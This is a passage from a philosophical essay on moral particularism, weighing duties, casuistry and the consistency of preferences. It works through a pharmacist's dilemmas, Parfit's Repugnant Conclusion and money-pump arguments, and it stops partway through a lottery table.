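The anti-theorist can also repeat Dennett's complaint about Mill that nobody has done the archangel's calculation, so nobody knows whether the theory justifies the rules we have. Nor does people's trust in the rules depend on expecting the theory to justify them. If a philosopher argued that utilitarianism permitted an ordinary murder, most people would suspect a mistake in his argument or in utilitarianism before they doubted the rule against murder.

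Hare could fairly object that to learn from experience that a rule works well, we need some idea of what working well means, and he at least supplies one. But a rough idea is often enough. Ana can see that fewer patients come to harm where staff report their errors, even without a standard for every possible case. She would need much more if a rule helped some people at the expense of others, because she would have to decide how much each of them counts.

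Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty, about what it is like to hold such a view. He coined the name "Government House utilitarianism" for an arrangement in which a few people know the theory and everyone else just follows the rules, as in a colony. Hare makes the same person both governor and governed. But people who feel a horror of harming patients don't think of it as a useful device, and someone who does may find that it has lost its force when she needs it. Dennett has a version of the same problem. Williams wanted a society whose ethical institutions don't depend on people misunderstanding how they work. Dennett concedes that this may be out of reach, since a moral first aid manual may have to persuade its readers partly by rhetoric.

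Ana's veto is vulnerable to the same problem. If she keeps it only because of the 4.8%, she will want to lift it the first evening she feels 99% sure. She will keep it more reliably if she refuses because a patient could die, though Hare could fairly reply that the calculation is a good reason to want to be someone who refuses on those grounds.

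## Judging a case that no rule settles

A few weeks after the business with the tablets, Ben asks Ana to promise not to repeat what he is about to tell her. She promises, and he says that he has hardly slept for a month. He has made no mistakes, though she has seen him count the same prescription twice. The next day their manager asks her whether Ben would be a good choice to run the pharmacy alone on Saturdays, and wants an answer by the end of the week.

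Ana's rough rules conflict. "Keep your promises" requires silence, "don't lie" rules out saying yes, and refusing to answer would reveal nearly everything to the manager. "Don't be terrible" doesn't help, because most tired people get through their Saturdays and most broken confidences do no lasting damage. She has several days, so she can't blame a crude answer on haste.

### Comparing it with settled cases

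Ana could start from cases she is sure about. She would keep Ben's secret if he had confided that he was getting divorced, whatever the manager asked, but she would tell the manager if he had confided that he drank at work. Sleeplessness is like the divorce because it is private and not his fault, and like the drinking because it could lead him to send out the wrong drug. The similarity to drinking matters more, since danger to patients was her reason for telling in that case. But the danger is smaller here, and a few good nights' sleep would end it. She should probably do something, though less than she would do about a drunk colleague.

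Philosophers call this method casuistry. Catholic priests who heard confessions developed it in detail in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, because they had to advise people whose troubles no commandment fully covered. Blaise Pascal ruined its reputation in the 1650s with his *Provincial Letters*, a satire in which he claimed that Jesuit casuists could find a respectable excuse for almost anything.

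In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to rehabilitate the method, partly because of their experience with a commission that the United States Congress set up in the 1970s to recommend how scientists should treat human subjects. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, who came from different professions and religions, and Toulmin worked for it. They report that the members largely agreed about what to recommend for particular kinds of research but appealed to different principles when they explained why. If the members had derived their recommendations from those principles, they should have disagreed about the recommendations too. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were more certain about the cases than about any principle.

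Eleven people who meet for years may also agree because they compromise, or because their upbringings were more alike than their religions suggest. The same commission later wrote the Belmont Report (1979), which sets out three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could apparently reach verdicts without shared principles, but they thought people who hadn't attended the meetings would need them.

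Casuistry works badly when the settled cases support opposite conclusions. Opponents of abortion compare it to killing a child, and defenders compare it to refusing someone the use of one's body. Each comparison fits in some respects, and neither side can work out from a list of cases which respects matter. Ana also had to decide which respects mattered when she gave danger more weight than privacy.

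### Weighing several duties

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross listed considerations of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought we have duties to keep promises, make amends for our wrongs, repay kindness, promote justice, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming people. He called these *prima facie* duties. The phrase suggests something that may turn out not to be a duty on closer inspection. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, prefers *pro tanto*, meaning that each duty really counts but others can outweigh it.

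Ana has a duty to keep her promise of silence to Ben, and she owes him some gratitude for the weekend shift he once covered. She also has a duty to protect the patients from harm. Ross does not rank his seven duties, and any fixed ranking would give absurd results in some cases. If promises always came before helping people, Ana would have to leave a man to drown if saving him would make her late for a lunch she had promised to attend. She could break any promise to help a stranger who stood to gain slightly more from it if helping always came first.

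A duty still matters when it is outweighed. If Ana tells the manager, she will owe Ben an apology even if she was right to do so. Hooker gives the example of someone who steals a stranger's change because it is the only way to telephone for an ambulance. The theft is justified, but the fact that it is a theft still counts against it.

According to Fesmire's *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism* (2018), John Dewey thought such conflicts arise because people's aspirations, the demands others make on them, and the praise and blame they give one another are separate sources of morality. Philosophers had built a theory on each, taking good, duty or virtue as basic and treating the other two as derivative. Dewey thought nothing guarantees that the three will agree, so hesitation is often a correct response, and conscientious people feel it most. Ana might hesitate even if she knew that Ben would make no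 mistakes on Saturday, because she would still have to mislead the manager or let Ben down. This is a reason to doubt the utilitarian view that she hesitates only because she doesn't know what will happen.

Ross's list can remind Ana of something she has overlooked, and it explains why each consideration matters, but it doesn't determine which should take priority. Ross relied on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

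### Seeing what to do

Aristotle held that ethics concerns particular cases, that its generalisations are true only for the most part, and that nobody should expect more exactness from it than the subject allows. He also thought that a young person could be a good mathematician but not yet wise about how to live, because such wisdom takes experience.

The philosopher John McDowell developed this idea in a 1979 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes his view that when people know how to act, it is because of their character and the way it makes them see a situation, rather than because of general principles. Suppose a kind man tries to write down everything he knows about kindness. He might begin with "tell people when they have food on their chin", then realize that it would be unkind to tell a bride this halfway through her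 vows. McDowell thinks that however long the man makes his list, he will eventually meet a case where following it mechanically would strike him as unkind, even though he hasn't changed his mind about kindness.

This rests on an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein about following rules. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule for interpreting the first, but he can misread that one too. At some point people just have to share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. This may well be true, but it applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, and nobody concludes that arithmetic has no rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Kantians would have little to worry about if their main principle were no more vulnerable to this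 problem than a basic rule of logic.

Describing moral judgment as perception also leaves open what produces the judgment. A fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules that she may be unable to state. And Ana can't literally see whether it would be right to let Ben work on Saturday, because Saturday hasn't happened yet. She has to imagine it, using a moral sense that her society trained, perhaps badly.

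Still, experience can help Ana think of an option that none of her rules mentions. By Thursday, she may notice that she doesn't have to choose between telling and hiding. She can let Ben know what the manager asked, explain that she won't lie, and give him the chance to turn down the Saturdays himself. Much of what people call good judgement is thinking of such options.

In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic similarly says it cares more about Claude's skill in handling real situations than about its ethical theorising. It observes that plenty of people have this skill with little interest in moral theory. The company also sets a few absolute prohibitions, which resemble Ana's veto.

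### Reasons that change sides

Ross thought that the weight of a duty varies but its direction doesn't, so a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that even the direction can change.

He begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think the thing is blue. The appearance now counts against the thing being red, rather than still counting in favor and being outweighed by a stronger reason.

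Ordinary reasons for action can also count for an act in one situation and against it in another. If nobody else will be at a certain spot, that may be a good reason to go there at noon but to stay away at midnight. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it is a reason to do it for someone protesting against an intrusive law.

Dancy then argues that moral reasons probably work the same way, since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be strange if they had a logic of their own. But moral principles require a feature to count the same way in every case. This is true of absolute principles, such as "lying is always wrong", and of Ross's more modest kind, on which a lie always counts against an act. Dancy concludes that if a feature can count for one act and against another, sound moral judgement can't depend on principles, although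 a few may happen to be true.

Suppose Ana thinks of a joke about look-alike boxes. In the staff room, where everyone is gloomy about the error, the fact that it's funny is a reason to tell it. At a dying patient's bedside, the same fact would make the joke worse. Wiping the sweat from a tired man's forehead is considerate, but in one of Dancy's darker examples the man is tired from torturing someone, and his comfort gives us no reason to do it.

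Critics reply that these examples describe the reasons incompletely. Hooker proposes that pleasure counts in favour of an act only if it is *non-sadistic*, and that a promise binds us only if it is morally permissible and was obtained without coercion or deception. Described this way, he argues, each feature always counts in the same direction. Similarly, he says the full reason for thinking the object red is that it looks red *and* that one believes the conditions are normal.

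Dancy answers that this confuses a reason with the conditions that allow it to be a reason. Ana's reason to keep Ben's secret is that she promised. The fact that Ben didn't threaten her only allows the promise to count, and is not itself a reason to keep the secret. Dancy also sees no obvious end to the list of exceptions.

Part of this dispute is only about how to describe the reasons, because both sides agree that a coerced promise differs from a free one. But particularists must show more than that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, since a rule could determine when it does each. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. It is also hard to imagine some features ever counting the other way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*,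 suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

Cullity and Holton (2018), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, describe a weaker view on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Ana needs only this weaker view, because she never claimed that principles were impossible. More radical particularists think that "it's judgment all the way down", as Berker puts it in *Particular Reasons*. They believe that no finite list of exceptionless principles could capture every moral truth.

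### Learning a word without a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that wrong acts must share some pattern that can be described without moral words. They start from the way our verdicts change with the facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she broke it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. A child hears the word "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and soon applies it to new ones, much as other people do. Without a pattern in the facts, they argue, the examples she had heard would not help her judge the next act.

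Dancy compares moral learning to learning the word "and". It usually joins things, as in "bread and butter", but English speakers also understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and "And what do you think you're doing?" He thinks they know a range of uses for the word, with no common core. In the same way, a teenager who sees that tact mattered at a funeral learns what difference tact can make, and learns to look out for it elsewhere without assuming that it will always matter.

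This describes the learner well, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith can ask what makes her new applications correct. One answer is that they follow a pattern nobody could usefully write down. Suppose that whether a promise counts depends on ten circumstances, each either present or absent. A complete table would have 1,024 rows. Someone might learn to respond correctly to most of them, as people learn to recognise a face, without being able to state a rule that covers the table. On this answer, the critics are right that there is a pattern, but it isn't a moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both sides generally agree that an enormous list matching facts to verdicts doesn't count as one, because it includes irrelevant facts and explains nothing.

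Other particularists don't accept that there is a pattern. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers what its subtitle calls a limited defence of the claim that moral terms are "shapeless", meaning that the acts they apply to share no natural feature. Nate Jackson (2016) accepts that particularism would face a serious objection if it couldn't make sense of moral education, and draws on Dewey to explain how such education could work.

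Hooker replies that parents say "lying is bad", not "lying is bad on this occasion", and that children want rules because they want to know what will make adults angry. Many children surely start this way, but that doesn't show they still rely on those rules once they grow up, just as having learned from recipes doesn't show that a cook still follows them.

### When people let someone jump the queue

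In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in how people judge exceptions to a rule nearly everyone knows, "no cutting in line". They wanted to describe these judgments precisely enough to build the ability to make them into machines. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and there were 25 scenarios in all. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants another without queuing again. In others, somebody wants a second soda, is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, or has a flight in twenty minutes.

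People answered yes or no to whether each person could go to the front. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how the act would affect the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone in the queue together. They separately judged how people would fare if everyone in that situation did the same.

If people had simply applied the rule "don't cut in", nearly all would have said no every time. A more refined rule would let someone go ahead only if they don't want the main thing the queue is for. That rule would let someone cut in for a spoon, but it would also allow a long list of questions about next week's catering order and forbid the diabetic to buy something sweet. The answers fitted neither rule. Approval varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. Of all the ratings, the one for what would happen if everyone did the same was most closely linked to people's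 verdicts.

Those degrees don't show that anybody was weighing considerations. Approval would also be 60% if sixty people in a hundred followed a strict rule that allows the spoon and forty followed one that forbids it. The link with "what if everyone did it?" is also ambiguous, because someone who already disapproves of the soda may predict chaos for that reason. Awad and colleagues tested whether asking the questions about consequences first changed people's verdicts, and found no effect in any scenario. They suspect that people had already thought about the consequences unprompted. But one would expect the same result if such thoughts made no difference.

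An earlier experiment by Sydney Levine and others gives better evidence because it varied the facts of the case. People read about a man who wants to use a new fishing hook that would ruin the lake if everybody used it. They judged him more harshly when many of his neighbours also wanted the hook than when few did, even though he would catch the same number of fish. So at least some people seem to use a general test that they may never have put into words.

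A hidden test is much less than a hidden moral theory. Like Kant's test of maxims, it gives different results when the same act is described differently. If everyone who needs a new spoon skips the queue, the queue barely slows down, but if everyone who wants something from the counter skips it, there is no queue left. Awad and colleagues also present their work as a study of what people *think* is right, so even a perfect model of people's answers would not show that those answers are correct.

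### Could anyone rely on her?

Ben told Ana about his sleep because he trusted her promise. Hooker thinks he would have been unwise to do so if all he had known about her was that she was a particularist.

Hooker imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry. Each asks you to help with the harvest this week and promises to help with yours next month. Without help, you will go bankrupt, but you have time to help only one of them. You can't sue either of them, and damage to their reputations won't make them keep their word. You know only their moral outlooks, and that both are completely committed to them. Gerry believes, like Ross, that a fair promise always counts. He would break one to protect the life or limb of someone close to him, but you can estimate how likely that is. Patty is a particularist. She may decide next month that her promise counts for nothing, and she thinks any fact could cancel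 it. Hooker says you should choose Gerry.

That seems right, but it is less damaging than it looks. If helping Patty costs you 10 and her help in return would save your harvest, worth 100, the deal is worthwhile as long as the chance that she will keep her word is above 10%. Hooker admits that some particularists are among the most dependable people he knows, though he suspects that they live by general principles and misdescribe themselves. He also concedes that someone who would never break a promise is the most trustworthy of all, yet mistaken about morality. So a moral outlook isn't true just because the people who hold it are reliable. Hooker uses reliability to choose between outlooks that are otherwise equally plausible.

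Dancy replies that a particularist can be as firm about a case as anyone else. If a woman needs medical help and I am the only person who can call for it, I must call, and no rule would add to that. A greater worry is that people will make exceptions for themselves, since they can always find some difference between their own case and everyone else's. Dancy thinks they should look again, as hard as they can, at whether the difference matters. He admits that this can fail, but points out that principles can fail too.

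Looking again is a weak safeguard, because the person who does it is the one who wanted the exception. Ana has better ones. Ben's reliance on her is a fact about the case, so she can give it great weight without believing that promises always count. She can also make a habit of keeping her word, because people confide in those who do. Such a habit is a strategy, and it would reassure Ben more than any account of how reasons work. But patients don't know Ana, so they would want the hospital to have a policy on exhausted pharmacists.

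### Whether practice needs theory

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that the search for a moral theory is a mistake. Theorists try to reduce ethics to one or two very general ideas, and he asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics to be that simple. We may need as many ideas as we use. Words like "treachery", "brutality" and "gratitude" both describe and judge an act, and much of what people know about right and wrong is how to use such words well. A theory that keeps only "right" and "good" has to leave that knowledge out or rebuild it.

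In an earlier essay, Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this. Williams said that this man has had one thought too many, since his wife might reasonably have hoped that her being his wife would be reason enough.

Annette Baier was more worried about how studying moral theories affects people. Students in an ethics course meet several rival theories, each with well-known objections, and she compared this to a course in comparative religion, which can leave believers with no faith. She also complained that moral theories focus on agreements between equals who could walk away, and neglect the trust that children place in parents or the sick in those who look after them. Ben's confidence in Ana is closer to this kind of trust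 than to a contract.

People who work on practical moral problems often share these doubts. In *why ambitious ethical theories don't serve applied ethics*, Peter Levine draws on fifteen years at a centre for applied ethics. He says that teachers may ask students what Kant would say about blockchain, but professional ethicists rarely write such papers. This is partly because choosing a theory means ignoring its respectable rivals, and partly because most of the disagreement is about what an action would lead to, which moral theory can't predict. Levine would rather use whatever helps than commit to one theory.

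In *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000), Martha Nussbaum replied that the opponents of theory confuse it with a system of rules. A rule often states what to do without explaining why, whereas a theory explains the point of the rule and so can also show when to break it. A new pharmacist who knows only the rule "never repeat a confidence" won't know what to do when the manager asks about Ben. If she knows that confidences matter because people need somewhere safe to admit their troubles, she can see why it is better to send Ben to the manager than to go behind his back.

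Nussbaum also argued that pieces of theory absorbed from religion, economics and custom still shape the perception of people who give theory up. They are less likely to question these pieces if nobody states them. Someone harmed by a custom needs to be able to say in general terms what is wrong with it, because those who benefit will see nothing wrong in the particular case.

This is a good argument for stating one's reasons and following them beyond the case at hand, but a weaker one for a theory that settles every case. A woman who protests that her employer pays men more for the same work needs the general claim that sex shouldn't affect wages, but not a principle that also tells her whether to keep Ben's secret. Nussbaum requires a theory to be general, explicit and reasonably systematic, and Williams attacked something more ambitious, so each could be largely right. Ana has an explicit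 reason for sending Ben to the manager, and it would apply to other confidences. If she kept collecting such reasons and removing the conflicts between them, she would gradually develop a theory by Nussbaum's standard, though she might still not know what to do when another colleague asked her to keep a secret.

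## What to do when preferences contradict each other

Ana could collect reasons for years without checking whether they fit together. A moral realist has an obvious motive to check, because two contradictory claims can't both be true. Ana never said that her judgements describe moral truths, so if two of them clash, she can apparently keep both.

Hanson wanted to fit simple principles to our noisy moral intuitions, as one fits a simple curve to noisy data. But a person who thinks there is no moral truth isn't measuring anything. Carlsmith, who writes as an anti-realist, asks why she shouldn't adopt complicated principles that fit all her judgements, or no principles at all. Whether she can do this without trouble depends on how her judgements conflict.

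### Plans that nobody can carry out

Suppose Ana decides both to buy a suit and not to buy it. By the time the shop closes, she will have done one or the other. Carlsmith says that such a policy "just isn't a thing". General resolutions can clash in the same way. Ana may resolve to give everyone equal consideration and also to be especially helpful to her friends, and she may hold both resolutions for years. But when her friend Ben and a stranger both ask for her only free hour, she has to break one of her resolutions.

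Carlsmith argues that consistency limits what people can have, so they can't keep all of their inconsistent views by saying, as they sometimes do, that they don't care much about consistency. Ana can't weigh consistency against her other wants and decide to do without it, because no action would be both buying the suit and not buying it.

A person can want two incompatible things without contradicting herself. Ana wanted to report the tablets and to be home by six, and when she couldn't do both, she gave one up. She would have contradicted herself only if she had decided to do both.

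It is also possible to act on intransitive preferences, which run in a circle. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Offered any two of them, she knows which to take. Offered all three, she can still pick one, although her preferences don't determine which. So her policy can be followed, even if something else is wrong with it.

### The child and the suit

People can also treat similar cases differently. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who asked whether you should wade in to save a drowning child if it would ruin your clothes. Carlsmith turns it into three claims:

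- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between these cases.

Each claim looks right, but they can't all be true. A person can easily act on the first two by rescuing nearby children and buying suits. The conflict arises only when she adds that the cases are alike. Carlsmith translates the claims into resolutions: she will blame people who let nearby children drown, she won't blame people who buy suits, and she will blame either both groups or neither. Nobody can keep all three resolutions. If she gives up the last, she has a workable policy, though it may be unfair.

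Suppose Ana would ruin a suit to save a child drowning in a pond, but doesn't want to give money to help distant children. She can justify treating the two cases differently if she finds a difference between them that she would accept elsewhere too. Distance alone is a poor candidate, because if she could save the child in the pond by pressing a button from another country, she would hardly think the distance excused her. The number of children is a better one, since the pond contains one child, while there will be distant children in need however much she gives. If a child fell into the pond every morning on her way to work, she would gladly ruin a suit on the first day, but after a few weeks she might think that somebody else should take a turn, or that the council should build a fence. This suggests that she is excused by how much she has already done, which is a decent reason to refuse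 the hundredth request for money, but only if she hasn't refused all the others.

A realist friend told Carlsmith that he takes the puzzle very seriously, but wouldn't if he stopped believing in moral truth. Carlsmith assumes that the friend would then buy the suit without claiming that the cases differ. The friend could do that, but if he met a man who bought suits and also walked past drowning children, he would struggle to explain what the man did wrong. He could say that a child in front of him moves him and a distant one doesn't, and the man could answer that neither moves him.

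### From a thousand splendid lives to a million dull ones

A more elaborate clash comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Carlsmith borrows his version of the argument from another philosopher, Michael Huemer. It compares three worlds, which could look like this:

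| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 people at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 1.2 | 1,201,200 | 1.2 |

The numbers measure how well each person's life goes. A life at 0 is neither worth living nor worse than no life. A life at 100 has everything one could hope for, and a life at 1 is barely worth living. Parfit pictured a life at 1 as one of Muzak and potatoes, and Carlsmith pictures a mildly contented lizard.

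A+ looks better than A. The original thousand people all gain a little, and the million newcomers, who live far away and take nothing from anyone, are glad to be alive. Even someone who doesn't care about the newcomers can approve of the change for the sake of the thousand.

Z looks better than A+. It has the same number of people, higher total and average welfare, and no inequality. The thousand lose 99.8 each, or 99,800 in total, while the million gain 0.2 each, or 200,000. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z should be better than A. Yet most people who compare A and Z directly would much rather have a thousand splendid lives than a million dull ones. The argument also works with bigger numbers, so it implies that for any utopia, however large and happy, there is a better world in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

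Someone who wants to keep A has to reject one of the steps. She could say that adding people whose lives are worse than average is slightly bad. Suppose each newcomer counts as a loss of 0.01. A million newcomers count as a loss of 10,000, which is worse than creating fifty people in torment at −100 each. She would have to prefer the fifty tormented people to a million who are glad to be alive. If she says instead that the newcomers make no difference, A+ is still better than A, because the original thousand gain. Judging worlds by their average doesn't work either. If five billion people live in hell at −100, adding five billion more at −90 raises the average but is a horrible thing to do. Carlsmith adds that anyone who cares about the average can't decide whether to have a child without knowing how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

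She could instead reject the move from A+ to Z because she thinks no number of tiny gains makes up for losing everything that made a thousand lives splendid. Carlsmith doesn't think the principle behind this move is especially obvious, and he is open to denying it. But if she started from Z, where everyone is equally badly off, she would have to approve of picking a thousand people at random, raising them to 101 and taking something from each of the million others, who have almost nothing. Some people would accept this so that there could be a few splendid lives.

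The problem also arises without creating new people. Imagine that somebody offers to improve every moment of your hundred years and add a billion years of a slightly pleasant nap. You might accept, since your old life gets better and the nap does no harm. Then he offers to make the nap a little more pleasant if you give up nearly everything you loved in the first hundred years. Those years would now be a tiny part of your life, about as much as the first five minutes are of an ordinary one. Accepting would therefore raise both your total and your average happiness, but it would leave you with a life like the lizard's.

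The remaining option is to accept that A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z, and to deny that "better than" must be transitive. Carlsmith says transitivity is probably the last of the three steps he would give up, but giving it up can look like the easiest option to someone who only wants to avoid Z.

### Scott Alexander declines to play

In his 2022 *Book Review* of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Scott Alexander compares being argued into a terrible conclusion to being mugged. A philosopher jumps out of the bushes and asks him whether drowning kittens is worse than petting them. When he says yes, the philosopher proves that he must allocate all the value in the world to geese. Alexander says that if his own commitments implied something like this, he would switch to others. If every set of axioms led somewhere terrible, he would "just refuse to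 extend things to infinity" and stay in World A, which in his version holds five billion extremely happy people.

He also imagines an AI that offers him twenty-eight changes to the world, each an obvious improvement on the last. If it admits that the final change will leave seagulls pecking out his eyes, he will refuse even the first.

This is sensible if he has to accept or refuse all the changes together. But suppose somebody offers him A+ and will never offer Z. If he refuses, a thousand people miss an improvement and nobody gains. If he accepts A+ on its own but refuses it when Z might follow, his choice between A and A+ depends on what other options there are. He can choose that way, but then he is no longer just staying with the world he likes.

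Alexander accepts some uncomfortable arguments. He agrees that if he thinks suffering is wrong and learns that animals suffer, he has to take their suffering into account. Carlsmith wonders why an anti-realist should feel bound even by this. The anti-realist could revise his principle once he sees what it implies, and say that only human suffering was ever wrong. Most people would find that shabby, probably because they suspect he cares more about eating meat than about the principle.

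Alexander later told his readers that, realistically, he had been doing philosophy like everyone else. He was more certain that Z was bad than that every step towards it was good, so he would reject whichever step he had to. He didn't know which one that was, and preferred to leave this part of population ethics vague until someone found rules that fitted his intuitions better.

Similarly, a mathematician who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 knows that it contains a mistake before she finds it. But she can usually find the error, such as a division by zero, whereas philosophers have studied Parfit's argument for decades without agreeing on which step is wrong. Carlsmith also objects that staying in World A settles only one choice. Alexander still needs a view on whether people should have children and how much to sacrifice so that later generations exist.

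Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Alexander is right that, if there is no moral truth to compel him, nobody can make him give up World A by producing a proof. Carlsmith keeps doing philosophy for a different reason, to understand what one is choosing, and he doesn't want to turn anyone into a lizard.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Economists and philosophers have a standard argument against intransitive preferences that doesn't depend on moral truth. Suppose Ana owns A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she pays £1 each time. She now has A again and is £3 poorer. The dealer can repeat the cycle, which is why philosophers call her a money pump.

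In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson shows how somebody might come to have preferences that form a cycle. In his example, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. You would give up $500 for the next rank, so you prefer full to associate and associate to assistant. But the extra $1,000 matters more to you than the gap between full and assistant, so you prefer assistant to full. Suppose you start with the full professor contract and bribe the dean $20 for each change to one you prefer. You switch to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. You have lost $60 and hold the contract you started with, and the dean can offer you the assistant contract again.

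Ana can stop this simple pump if she foresees all three offers. She knows that if she takes B, she will then pay to exchange it for A. Since she would rather have C than pay to get A back, she accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C.

Gustafsson answers with a cleverer pump. This time the dealer first asks Ana for £1 to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. Ana works backwards. At the last stage she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the stage before, she would take B, because she prefers it to C. So her choice now is between paying £1 to keep A and ending up with B. She would rather have A, even at that price, so she pays for something she could have kept for nothing. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers can cost her over a million.

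An anti-realist can understand the money-pump argument because it relies only on caring about money. Carlsmith used to like it a lot and now likes it less. In ordinary life, nobody offers to trade us one possible world for another, and trades that form a strict circle seem rare. Someone who wants more money or influence would probably gain more from practising public speaking than from making her obscure preferences consistent.

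### Sticking to a plan

Ana also has a simpler defence. When she sees that she could get any of the three, she can pick the one she would choose if they were all in front of her, and stick to it. If she picks A, she refuses to pay the £1 and turns down B and C. Carlsmith gives this answer to an imaginary friend with intransitive preferences, and cites Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) for a fuller defence. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to her plans, and questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

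Gustafsson thinks the defence fails at the last stage. Ana is holding A, the dealer is offering C, and she prefers C. If she refuses, she chooses against her own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Her reason for making the plan is also gone, because the dealer has no more offers with which to exploit her. If she replies that she now prefers A because she planned to keep it, Gustafsson asks why a past decision should matter to her for its own sake. And if the plan changed her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she escaped the pump by giving up her circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do.

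Carlsmith isn't convinced that it is irrational to keep a commitment you would now prefer to break. He mentions another of Parfit's cases, in which you are stranded in the desert and a driver will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him once you arrive. In town, you would rather keep the money. If you always act on your latest preference and the driver is good at reading people, he leaves you in the desert.

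Ana already keeps promises she would sometimes like to break. Someone who lives by preferences and strategies should find this defence more natural than Gustafsson does. The hitchhiker's case is slightly different, since he gains a ride by being someone who keeps his word, while Ana gains only the £1 and loses the C she would have preferred.

A plan also helps only if she knows what options she will have. Someone may prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla when those are the only flavours, then pay to switch to vanilla when she learns that there is also strawberry, even though she has learned nothing about how any of them taste. This looks sillier than exchanging a circus ticket for an opera ticket and then switching back because the singer is ill.

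But some circular preferences are hard to criticise. Carlsmith heard this example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child. She would rather have no child than have one and pay for a very expensive operation that would make the child very happy. But if she had the child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it. Believing that there is no such operation, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it exists and, thinking it is too late to avoid the pregnancy, pays to sign up for it. When she learns that she isn't pregnant yet, she pays to avoid becoming pregnant. She is back where she started with less money, even though each of her decisions made sense.

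One can reply that her preferences were never really circular. Having a child whose operation you refuse to pay for is different from having a child who cannot have one, so there were more than three outcomes. That seems right, but the same reply could defend anyone whose preferences seem circular. A full professorship that you bribed the dean to get back is also different from one that you simply kept. If every such difference counts, no series of choices could violate transitivity.

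Gustafsson sees this danger and counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal account of rationality. It also weakens the argument against its original target, a person who recognises no standard beyond her preferences. She was supposed to fear losing money whatever she wanted, but now she has to accept that some wants are unreasonable even if she has them.

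### What it costs to remove the circle

Carlsmith argues that an agent with intransitive preferences must give something up to escape a money pump, though people who use money pumps often speak as if stopping were easy. If she keeps A, she acts against her preference for C over A. If she moves to C and stays there, she acts against her preference for B over C. If she goes on to B and stays there, she acts against her preference for A over B. None of these preferences was a mistake, and she may care about each of them more than she cares about £3.

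The price is clearer with Parfit's worlds. To remove that circle, someone has to do one of three things:

- accept a million dull lives in place of a thousand splendid ones;
- oppose a change that makes everyone better off and adds people who are glad to be alive;
- oppose a change that raises the total and the average and makes everyone equal.

Tossing a coin to choose between the contradictory preferences would be less arbitrary, but it wouldn't remove the loss, and few people would want a decision such as whether they become a lizard to be made that way.

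A defender of coherence can compare the preferences to three people who keep undoing one another's work. If each person wanted as much as possible of some good, they could agree on an exchange rate and all do better. Carlsmith finds this comparison useful in places, but it gives the preferences more structure than they have. Ana's preference for A over B is only a disposition to choose A when those two are on offer. It isn't a desire for as much A as possible, and it involves nothing that could be traded.

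He also thinks the argument addresses the wrong kind of question. Once someone has a goal, we can usually tell whether a plan serves it. But the agent with circular preferences is deciding which goals to have. Several quite different sets would each save her the money, so the prospect of saving it doesn't help her choose among them.

### Apples, oranges, pears and grapes

Another argument against circles needs no dealer. Suppose Ana prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between two lotteries, and a fair coin decides what she gets:

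| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | apple | pear |
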